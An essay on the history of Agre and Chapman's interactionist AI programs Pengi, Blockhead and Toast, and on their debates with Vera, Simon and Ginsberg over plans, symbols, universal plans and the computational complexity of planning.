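When no single ice cube lines up with a bee, Pengi can use two. The penguin kicks the first cube so that it slides into the second and stops in line with the bee. The penguin then moves behind the first cube and kicks it again, at the bee.

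In Agre's comparison, a conventional planner might simulate the slide in its world model before the first kick and deduce where the cube would stop. Pengi instead examines the board. One of its operations starts at a marker, crosses empty space in a given direction and drops another marker on the first object it meets. Pengi can use such operations to check that the path is clear and that the second cube is in the right place.

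The difference is greater at the second kick. Pengi kicks because a cube, a bee and the penguin are now in the right positions, whereas the planner's executive would kick because it had reached step two. Pengi would do the same if a bee had happened to kick the cube there. A planner could check before each step that the step's conditions still held, but Agre replied that such checks show when a plan is going wrong, not when a better option has come up.

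The comparison uses a hypothetical planner and leaves out how each program gets the trick. A planner that knew how cubes slide might work the trick out for itself, but Pengi has it because Agre and Chapman thought of it in advance and built the circuitry for it. Pengi's machinery could be so simple partly because they had done some of the planner's work themselves.

Agre reported that Pengi won from time to time and played a little better than he did, but he called himself a beginner and considered Chapman far more expert. He acknowledged that he and Chapman wrote all its routines by hand and that it learned nothing, which was part of Dreyfus's complaint. He also noted that Pengi always had the whole board in view, so nothing could be behind it, and he suspected that it could judge more spatial relations at once than a person can.

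Pengi's visual system was partly simulated. It looked up answers in the game program's own data instead of analysing an image of the game, as Agre openly acknowledged. The central system still received only the results of particular visual operations, but Pengi's success is little evidence of whether a real visual system could supply those results fast enough.

### Plans, variables and symbols

Many people who heard about Pengi thought Agre had renamed the old ideas. They asked whether its circuit was really a plan and its markers variables. Agre replied that one could say so by using these words "so broadly as to border on uselessness". He distinguished a variable, which relates two things inside a machine, from a marker, which connects the agent to something in the world, such as the bee it is tracking.

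Others asked whether the image of the board was a world model, and whether tracing a cube's path across it was simulation. Agre conceded that the distinction was less clear than it seemed, but answered that an image records patterns of light from one position, not a list of objects and their relations. This defence of the design is reasonable, but it fits the actual program poorly, since its visual system read the positions of objects from the game's data.

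Another objection was that Pengi would need names if one bee were especially dangerous. Agre invited the objector to pick a monster in a video game and try to keep track of it while playing, which is almost impossible. People can usually tell apart the things that matter to them because those things look different or have their own places. Agre accepted that proper names are sometimes useful, but thought they belonged to language and should not be basic elements of every representation.

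Herbert Simon, whose ant had been one of Agre's examples of interactionism, wrote *Situated Action* (1993) with Alonso Vera, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper responded to a loose group of researchers, including Agre and Lucy Suchman, who doubted that intelligence consists mainly in processing symbols. It defined a symbol as a pattern that can stand for something and that a system can compare with other patterns. By this definition, the-bee-that-is-chasing-me is a symbol, even though it can refer to different bees at different times. The paper pointed out that "she" and "that block" also change their reference, and everyone still counts them as symbols. Vera and Simon regarded Pengi's markers as internal representations too, since nothing is physically attached to the bees.

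They also described a conventional program that behaves in the way Agre wanted. It solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The program finds the largest disk not yet on the goal peg and moves it if it can. If another disk is in the way, it tries to move that one first. It stores no sequence of moves, so it can carry on if someone rearranges the disks halfway through. It uses ordinary condition-action rules and, like Pengi, picks out objects by their current role. Vera had also worked with Bonnie John and Newell on a Soar model of an expert player of *Super Mario Bros. 3*, which tracked the "closest enemy" in a similar way.

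Pengi meets Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol system. But Vera and Simon also counted the information in DNA as symbolic, and a definition that broad gives little guidance on how a program should work. Agre objected to plans that dictate action, models that copy the world, and names that do not depend on the agent's position. He called his own scheme a form of representation. Vera and Simon concluded that people both plan and respond directly to events, and Agre and Chapman had already written that "nobody could doubt that people often make and follow plans".

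The Tower of Hanoi program is a more serious challenge. It shows that a program can respond flexibly to a changing situation while using conventional rules, so Pengi's flexibility is not evidence that AI needed to abandon them. Agre could still argue that Pengi's central system is simpler, but Vera and Simon doubted that such a system could stay as simple in harder tasks. In their view, Pengo was not a complex task, because the player controls a single figure and can see everything that matters.

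Agre answered Vera and Simon the same year in *The Symbolic Worldview*. The title fits his older complaint about how broadly AI researchers used their terms. *Situated cognition*, a later assessment of the debate, holds that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims but overlooked a reading of those claims that may contain a revolutionary insight. Agre seems to have borne no grudge. In a message to a mailing list, he called Simon brilliant and wrote that the lesson for critics was to find simple, clear ways of explaining why people needed to get beyond the dichotomies in such disputes.

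### A bird's-eye view

Agre later judged that both programs kept a bird's-eye view of their worlds, and that neither was a clear-cut alternative to the AI he had criticised. The running argument system received a full description of the table on every cycle. Pengi's central system received no such description of the maze, but Pengi still had a fixed overhead view of the whole maze, unlike a person making breakfast, who has no such view of the kitchen.

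In his 1997 essay, Agre recalled spending several years trying to reform AI from within. He said he left computing because he had nothing more to say by writing programs. By then he thought that talk of developing alternatives to a technical field was mostly misleading.

According to Agre, AI researchers already expected any particular mechanism to prove inadequate eventually, and considered it successful if it revealed problems and improved their intuitions for the next one. Agre went further and advised looking for an inherited assumption behind each failure. He had done this with the renamed blocks, when he traced a count of rule firings back to the assumption that perception supplies a world of objects with names.

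## Formal arguments about planning, scale and the environment

While Agre was writing his first program, David Chapman was proving theorems about the kind of planner Agre wanted to replace. Chapman's *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985) dealt with goals that have several parts, such as getting block A onto B and B onto C. Such a planner builds its plan bit by bit and keeps checking whether the unfinished plan would work.

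As Agre summarised the results, the planner can make this check in a reasonable time only under eight assumptions. Actions happen in single steps, and their effects never depend on the circumstances. The planner never has to work out side effects, and the plan has no loops or branches. Facts about the world and the parts of the goal are all simple statements. Resources never run short, and changes happen only as a result of actions.

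Making breakfast violates several of these assumptions. Butter melts while the cook is doing something else, the stove has a fixed number of burners, and the effect of lighting one depends on what is on it. Dropping any one of the eight makes the check intractable, meaning the time it takes can grow exponentially. Adding a single element to the problem might double that time. Even with all eight, the planner's search is not guaranteed to find a correct plan when one exists.

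### Why Agre did not call this a refutation

Agre and Chapman were very pleased at first, because they hoped to turn the theorems into a general argument against planning. But in his dissertation, Agre wrote that this kind of complexity result has "almost nothing to do with" AI. The theorems describe the worst case, and nobody expects a person to be able to plan for that. A planner could use rules of thumb that occasionally fail, or settle for plans that are nearly right. To prove anything about such a planner, a theorist would have to define an average case and say how much an occasional failure matters, and Agre saw no way to do that without knowing a great deal about the agent's situation.

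Agre also thought complexity theory was mentalist, because it models computation as a sealed machine that receives a problem, works on it and returns an answer. The machine retains nothing from one problem to the next and cannot gather more information, so the input has to contain everything that might be relevant. He considered this an odd way to measure how well an agent's machinery suits its life.

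Agre was not entirely consistent about this. A month before he submitted the dissertation, *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) put Chapman's results first among its reasons for doubting that plans are like programs. The two positions are compatible if the results count only against a guarantee that a finished plan will reach its goal. Early planning research was attractive partly because such guarantees could be proved, and Chapman's theorems made the proofs unattainable as descriptions of the world become more realistic. The theorems do not apply to a planner without the guarantee, but its designer needs another reason to expect the plans to work.

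### Ginsberg's count

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg, an AI researcher at Stanford, used a complexity argument against Pengi. He criticised agents that choose each action by looking up their current situation in a large table. Marcel Schoppers had proposed such tables two years earlier and called them universal plans. Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions.

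Suppose an agent has three yes-or-no sensors, which vary independently, and one action that it can either take or not take. A table that lists the agent's choice for each combination of sensor readings needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill it in. With n sensors the table has 2ⁿ rows, so twenty sensors give about a million rows and thirty give about a billion.

A circuit of logic gates, like Pengi's, can be much smaller than the table it replaces, so Ginsberg also counted circuits. With g gates, n sensors and a actions, there are at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits, because each gate is one of 16 types and each wire starts at a gate or a sensor. For twenty sensors and one action, g must be about 31,000 before this limit reaches the number of possible tables. For thirty sensors, g must be about 20 million. Most universal plans therefore have no small circuit.

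Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations, and a universal plan has to provide an action for each. He accepted that Agre and Chapman did not claim to cover every situation. He classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that sometimes picks a poor action, and thought this reasonable for a video game, where speed matters. But such an agent cannot improve its choice by thinking longer, and Ginsberg regarded that ability as the mark of cognition.

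Ginsberg imagined stacking blocks while a baby keeps moving them. He might carry two blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, depending on whose baby it was. He accepted that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, but he objected to preparing for every situation. He thought an agent would need to plan again when something sufficiently unexpected happened.

### Chapman's reply

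Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered that the same count would make vision impossible, since an image has an enormous number of possible pixel combinations. The count applies to arbitrary functions, whereas seeing and acting have a great deal of structure that a designer can exploit. He added that Pengi's actions are not a function of its current sensor readings alone, because the positions of its visual markers depend on what it has just been doing.

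Chapman illustrated this point with Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day. It has a visual system like Pengi's and a central circuit of 152 gates, and it copies any stack of lettered blocks. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways.

Blockhead keeps one marker on the block it has to copy next. It finds another block with the same letter, moves another marker to the top of the pile on that block, and moves the pile to the table one block at a time. It then adds the block to the new stack and moves the first marker up by one. The copy is complete when that marker is over empty space. The procedure is the same whichever blocks are in the pile, so the circuit doesn't need a separate response to each arrangement.

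This refutes the fruitcake example and the idea that a huge number of situations always requires a huge circuit. It is a weaker reply to the story of the baby. Chapman found the stacking procedure himself and built it in, and he offered no reason to think that every task has such a compact solution or that an agent could find it. He admitted that Pengi was specific to its game and could not detect some kinds of novelty, but he regarded these as limits of one program and not of the research.

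In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) thought that he and Chapman at least agreed on the distinction between systems that specify an action for every situation and systems that specify actions only for some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Agre's running argument system resembles the second kind, since it stored its reasoning but still ran its rules when something new came up.

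Later formal work supports Chapman's point about structure. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, found that his universal plans for stacking N blocks grow only as N³, although the number of states grows roughly as Nᴺ. For nine blocks, N³ is 729 and Nᴺ is about 387 million. The plans stay small because they use variables that can stand for different blocks at different times. This fits Agre's diagnosis that giving every object its own name makes an agent's task harder. But it also means that variables, which Agre had passed over in favour of markers, can remove much of the difficulty.

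There is still a limit on what structure can do. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) judged that the 1989 exchange had been ingenious but had not settled the question formally. They proved that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, some problems in a standard planning language have no universal plan that is compact, quick to consult and certain to reach the goal whenever it is reachable. A designer can give up compactness and use a huge table, or give up speed and run a planner before every move.

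The proof does not count against Pengi, because nobody guaranteed that Pengi would win or expected it to handle every problem. It is also a worst-case result, and so open to Agre's earlier objection. Ginsberg's more modest conclusion still holds, because an agent that has to deal with arbitrary problems cannot rely on a small set of prepared responses.

### Putting the environment into symbols

Chapman appealed to the structure of the world but did not give a general account of it. Agre and Ian Horswill, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, attempted one in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997). They used "lifeworld" to mean an environment described through the customary activities, tools and conventions that give it significance for those who live in it. A cat and a person can share a kitchen, for example, but have different lifeworlds.

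Hospitals show how conventions can simplify a task. Nobody can see whether an object is sterile, so the staff treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is in its paper wrapper and dirty if it is in the trash. They also wash their hands and disinfect rooms regularly, whether or not there is an immediate need.

An environment is a pair E = (S, A), where S is the set of states the world can be in and A is the set of actions. Each action is a function a: S → S that turns one state into another. A policy p: S → A assigns an action to every state. A goal is a set of states, and a policy solves the problem if following it eventually brings the world into one of them.

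A policy is mathematically the same as Ginsberg's universal plan. But Agre and Horswill used the policy as a theorist's description of what an agent does, and left open what machinery produces the behaviour. They could then ask which features of an environment allow simple machinery to follow a policy that covers an enormous number of states.

One such feature is factorization, in which the state space splits into parts, S = S₁ × S₂, that the agent can deal with separately. A car in a grid of eight by eight city blocks has 64 possible positions, but a driver can use one policy for the row and another for the column, with eight entries each. This works only if the agent can change one part without disturbing the other. For example, if a single switch flips two lamps together and only one is on, flipping the switch will never turn both on.

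Another is reduction, which ignores details that make no difference. A projection π turns each detailed state s′ into a simpler state π(s′). It is a reduction if the actions in the two environments match, meaning that acting and then dropping the details gives the same result as dropping the details and then acting (π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′))). The agent can then choose an action in the simple environment and carry out the matching action in the real one.

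### Cooking without a schedule

Agre and Horswill applied this analysis to Toast, their program that simulates a short-order cook. Toast treats ingredients as materials, which can only move forward through a fixed series of states. An egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, and then to burnt if the heating continues. The whole policy for an egg is therefore to break it, beat it, heat it and stop before it burns.

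Tools such as whisks and pans get dirty, but washing a whisk does not affect the egg. Agre and Horswill could therefore prove that a kitchen with dirty tools reduces to one in which the tools are always clean. That kitchen reduces to one with no tools, because a tool that is always in the same state makes no difference to what the cook should do next.

Ten eggs with five possible states each have nearly ten million combinations. Toast can use the same short policy for every egg, as long as something determines which one is "the egg" at the moment. Agre and Horswill called this link between "the egg" and a particular egg a binding, and it gives deictic representation a mathematical form. The order in which Toast chooses eggs also matters. If it always takes the first unfinished egg in a fixed order, it will finish them one after another, but if it chooses in no particular order from an endless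 supply, it may keep starting new eggs and never finish any.

Toast has no internal record of which eggs it has started. In the original version, an egg belonged to a cooking task if it had been broken. A later version used location instead. Eggs on the counter or in the frying pan were being cooked, and eggs in the refrigerator were not. Toast only had to face its workspace and look for an egg. With two workspaces, it could cook two eggs by turning from one to the other, and the direction it faced determined which egg it worked on.

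In one run, Agre and Horswill asked their program, Toast, for an omelette, two pancakes, a slice of toast and a set table. Toast started the toaster while the butter for the omelette was melting, and began to set the table while the bread was toasting. It buttered the toast after the toaster popped, and then went back to the omelette. On each cycle it looked for something that was ready for its next step, rather than following a schedule.

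Agre and Horswill also proved that an agent can switch between two such jobs and complete both, provided that each job keeps getting a turn and the two involve separate objects. Read strictly, the second condition requires a separate pan and whisk for each egg. In the mathematics, only the agent's actions change anything, so an egg left in a hot pan stays as it is until the agent heats it again. The program's burners and toaster do act by themselves, but the proof does not cover food that burns while the cook is busy. The formal version of interactionism therefore shares two of the assumptions that Chapman had found in conventional planning, one about limited resources and the other about processes that run by themselves.

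Agre and Horswill's partial defence was that people arrange their surroundings to make such assumptions nearly true. Most cooks avoid scheduling problems by owning enough pans, and mainly run into trouble when they cook for more people than their kitchen suits. Kettles whistle when they need attention. A driver who always keeps a working flashlight in the car doesn't have to plan for a breakdown in the dark before every trip. The proofs depend on these claims about how people live but don't establish how widely they hold.

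The analysis also assumes that the cook can easily see what state things are in, that one egg is as good as another, and that people use objects in customary ways. Agre and Horswill considered the last assumption the most significant limitation, because people often improvise, for example by opening a lid with the handle of a spoon. They did not claim that anyone could live without serious thought, or that Toast's design was very general.

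### Plans as directions

Agre and Chapman also wanted to explain what people use plans for if plans don't work like programs. Some conventional systems already had a little flexibility. In the early 1970s, the program that carried out plans for the mobile robot Shakey could skip steps whose purpose had already been achieved. Agre admired this work but thought its designers should have abolished the division between planning and execution.

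Agre and Chapman proposed that a plan is one resource among others, and that using one is like following another person's directions. They gave three people who didn't know the area Agre's one-sentence directions to the subway. The directions mentioned Essex Street, which had no sign at that corner, and left out a fence that the walkers had to go around. The missing sign bothered them, but all three found the station without difficulty.

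Agre and Chapman also studied videotapes of people playing arcade games together. When one player said "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left immediately. There might be no doorway yet, or a monster on the right to kill first. If the only sensible turn was to the right, the player might assume the speaker had mixed up the words, and turn right. In each case, the players treated the instruction as obeyed.

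Such examples show that people can use very incomplete plans, but not how they do it. Chapman argued that such plans are easier to make, because they need to cover only the points where the right course isn't clear, and that this avoids the intractability of conventional planning. But some of the difficulty may pass to the user, who has to work out what the plan means in the situation at hand. Agre and Chapman acknowledged that this interpretation can be arbitrarily complex. They hypothesized that people acquire the skill by talking to one another while doing things together, and that following one's own plan is much like following someone else's instructions. They had no program that could do either, and described many of the technical questions as still ill-defined.
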